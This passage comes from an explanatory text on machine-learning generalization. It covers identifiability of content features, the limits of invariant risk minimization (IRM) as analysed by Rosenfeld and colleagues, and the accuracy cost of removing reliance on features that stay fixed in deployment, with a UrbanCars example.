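The network recovers content only as a block, up to an invertible mapping, so it need not separate the parts of the content from each other. If the content is a shape number a and a size number b, for instance, the network may store a + b and a − b. If the alterations never change the key's yellow color, that color counts as content along with the shape, and a policy that uses the network's description can rely on either.

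Several assumptions may fail in practice. The factors must vary continuously, and f must be smooth and invertible, so that the image reveals every factor. The shrunken maze images in which lines disappeared would violate this. Training must also compare versions that share their content, whereas ordinary domain randomization usually presents each scene separately. Lee and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by penalizing differences between a network's responses to original and scrambled images.

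### How many environments invariance needs

Another method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), is meant to find features whose relation to the correct answer stays the same across environments. It learns a representation of the input for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculate how many training environments IRM needs.

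In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, and two groups of features depend on it:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²I), z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²I).

N denotes a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. The values μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e may differ between environments. The learner receives a mixture of all the features, with each example labeled by environment, and has unlimited examples from each environment.

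If the features are mixed linearly and there are more training environments than changeable features, the invariant risk minimization (IRM) solution uses only the stable features. If the number of environments is equal or smaller, the solution also relies on changeable features. With ten changeable features, 11 suitably different environments are enough and ten are not, even with a billion examples from each. When there are too few environments, a classifier that uses only changeable features can have a lower training error than the best classifier that uses only stable ones.

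An environment in this sense is a particular relation between features and labels, so it differs from a level. All of CoinRun's ordinary levels count as a single environment with respect to the coin's position. A shortcut whose relation to the label never changes in training is a stable feature for the learner.

The result is worse for nonlinear mixtures. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that scores almost perfectly on the IRM objective and matches the stable classifier on nearly all training data. In environments different enough from those in training, it behaves like an ordinary classifier, and its accuracy is close to zero if the changeable features reverse their relation to the label. Like Theorem 1, this construction does not show that real training would find such a classifier.

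The threshold also depends on this model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes other cases where a common version of IRM fails even with infinitely many training environments.

### Features that deployment never changes

Relying on an unvaried feature does no harm if the feature also stays the same in deployment. A policy that goes to yellow things will always find the key if every key is yellow and nothing else is. Similarly, a robot can rely on the height of a table that is bolted to the floor.

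Removing reliance on such a feature can even reduce performance. On UrbanCars, the DI method with both labels scored 89.0 percent on the usual mix of images, compared with 97.6 percent for ordinary training. Suppose a share q of the images in deployment have two misleading cues, in addition to the few in the usual mix. Accuracy is then

97.6 − 69.2q for ordinary training,

89.0 + 0.4q for DI.

DI is the better choice only if more than about 12 percent of the images are of this kind (q ≈ 0.12). For Last Layer Ensemble, which loses much less accuracy, the threshold is about 1.4 percent.

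A designer can make this comparison only for features someone has thought to measure. Average accuracy may also be the wrong standard if a rare error does serious harm. Conditions can change without anyone planning it, as they did for OpenAI's robot hand between 2018 and 2019.
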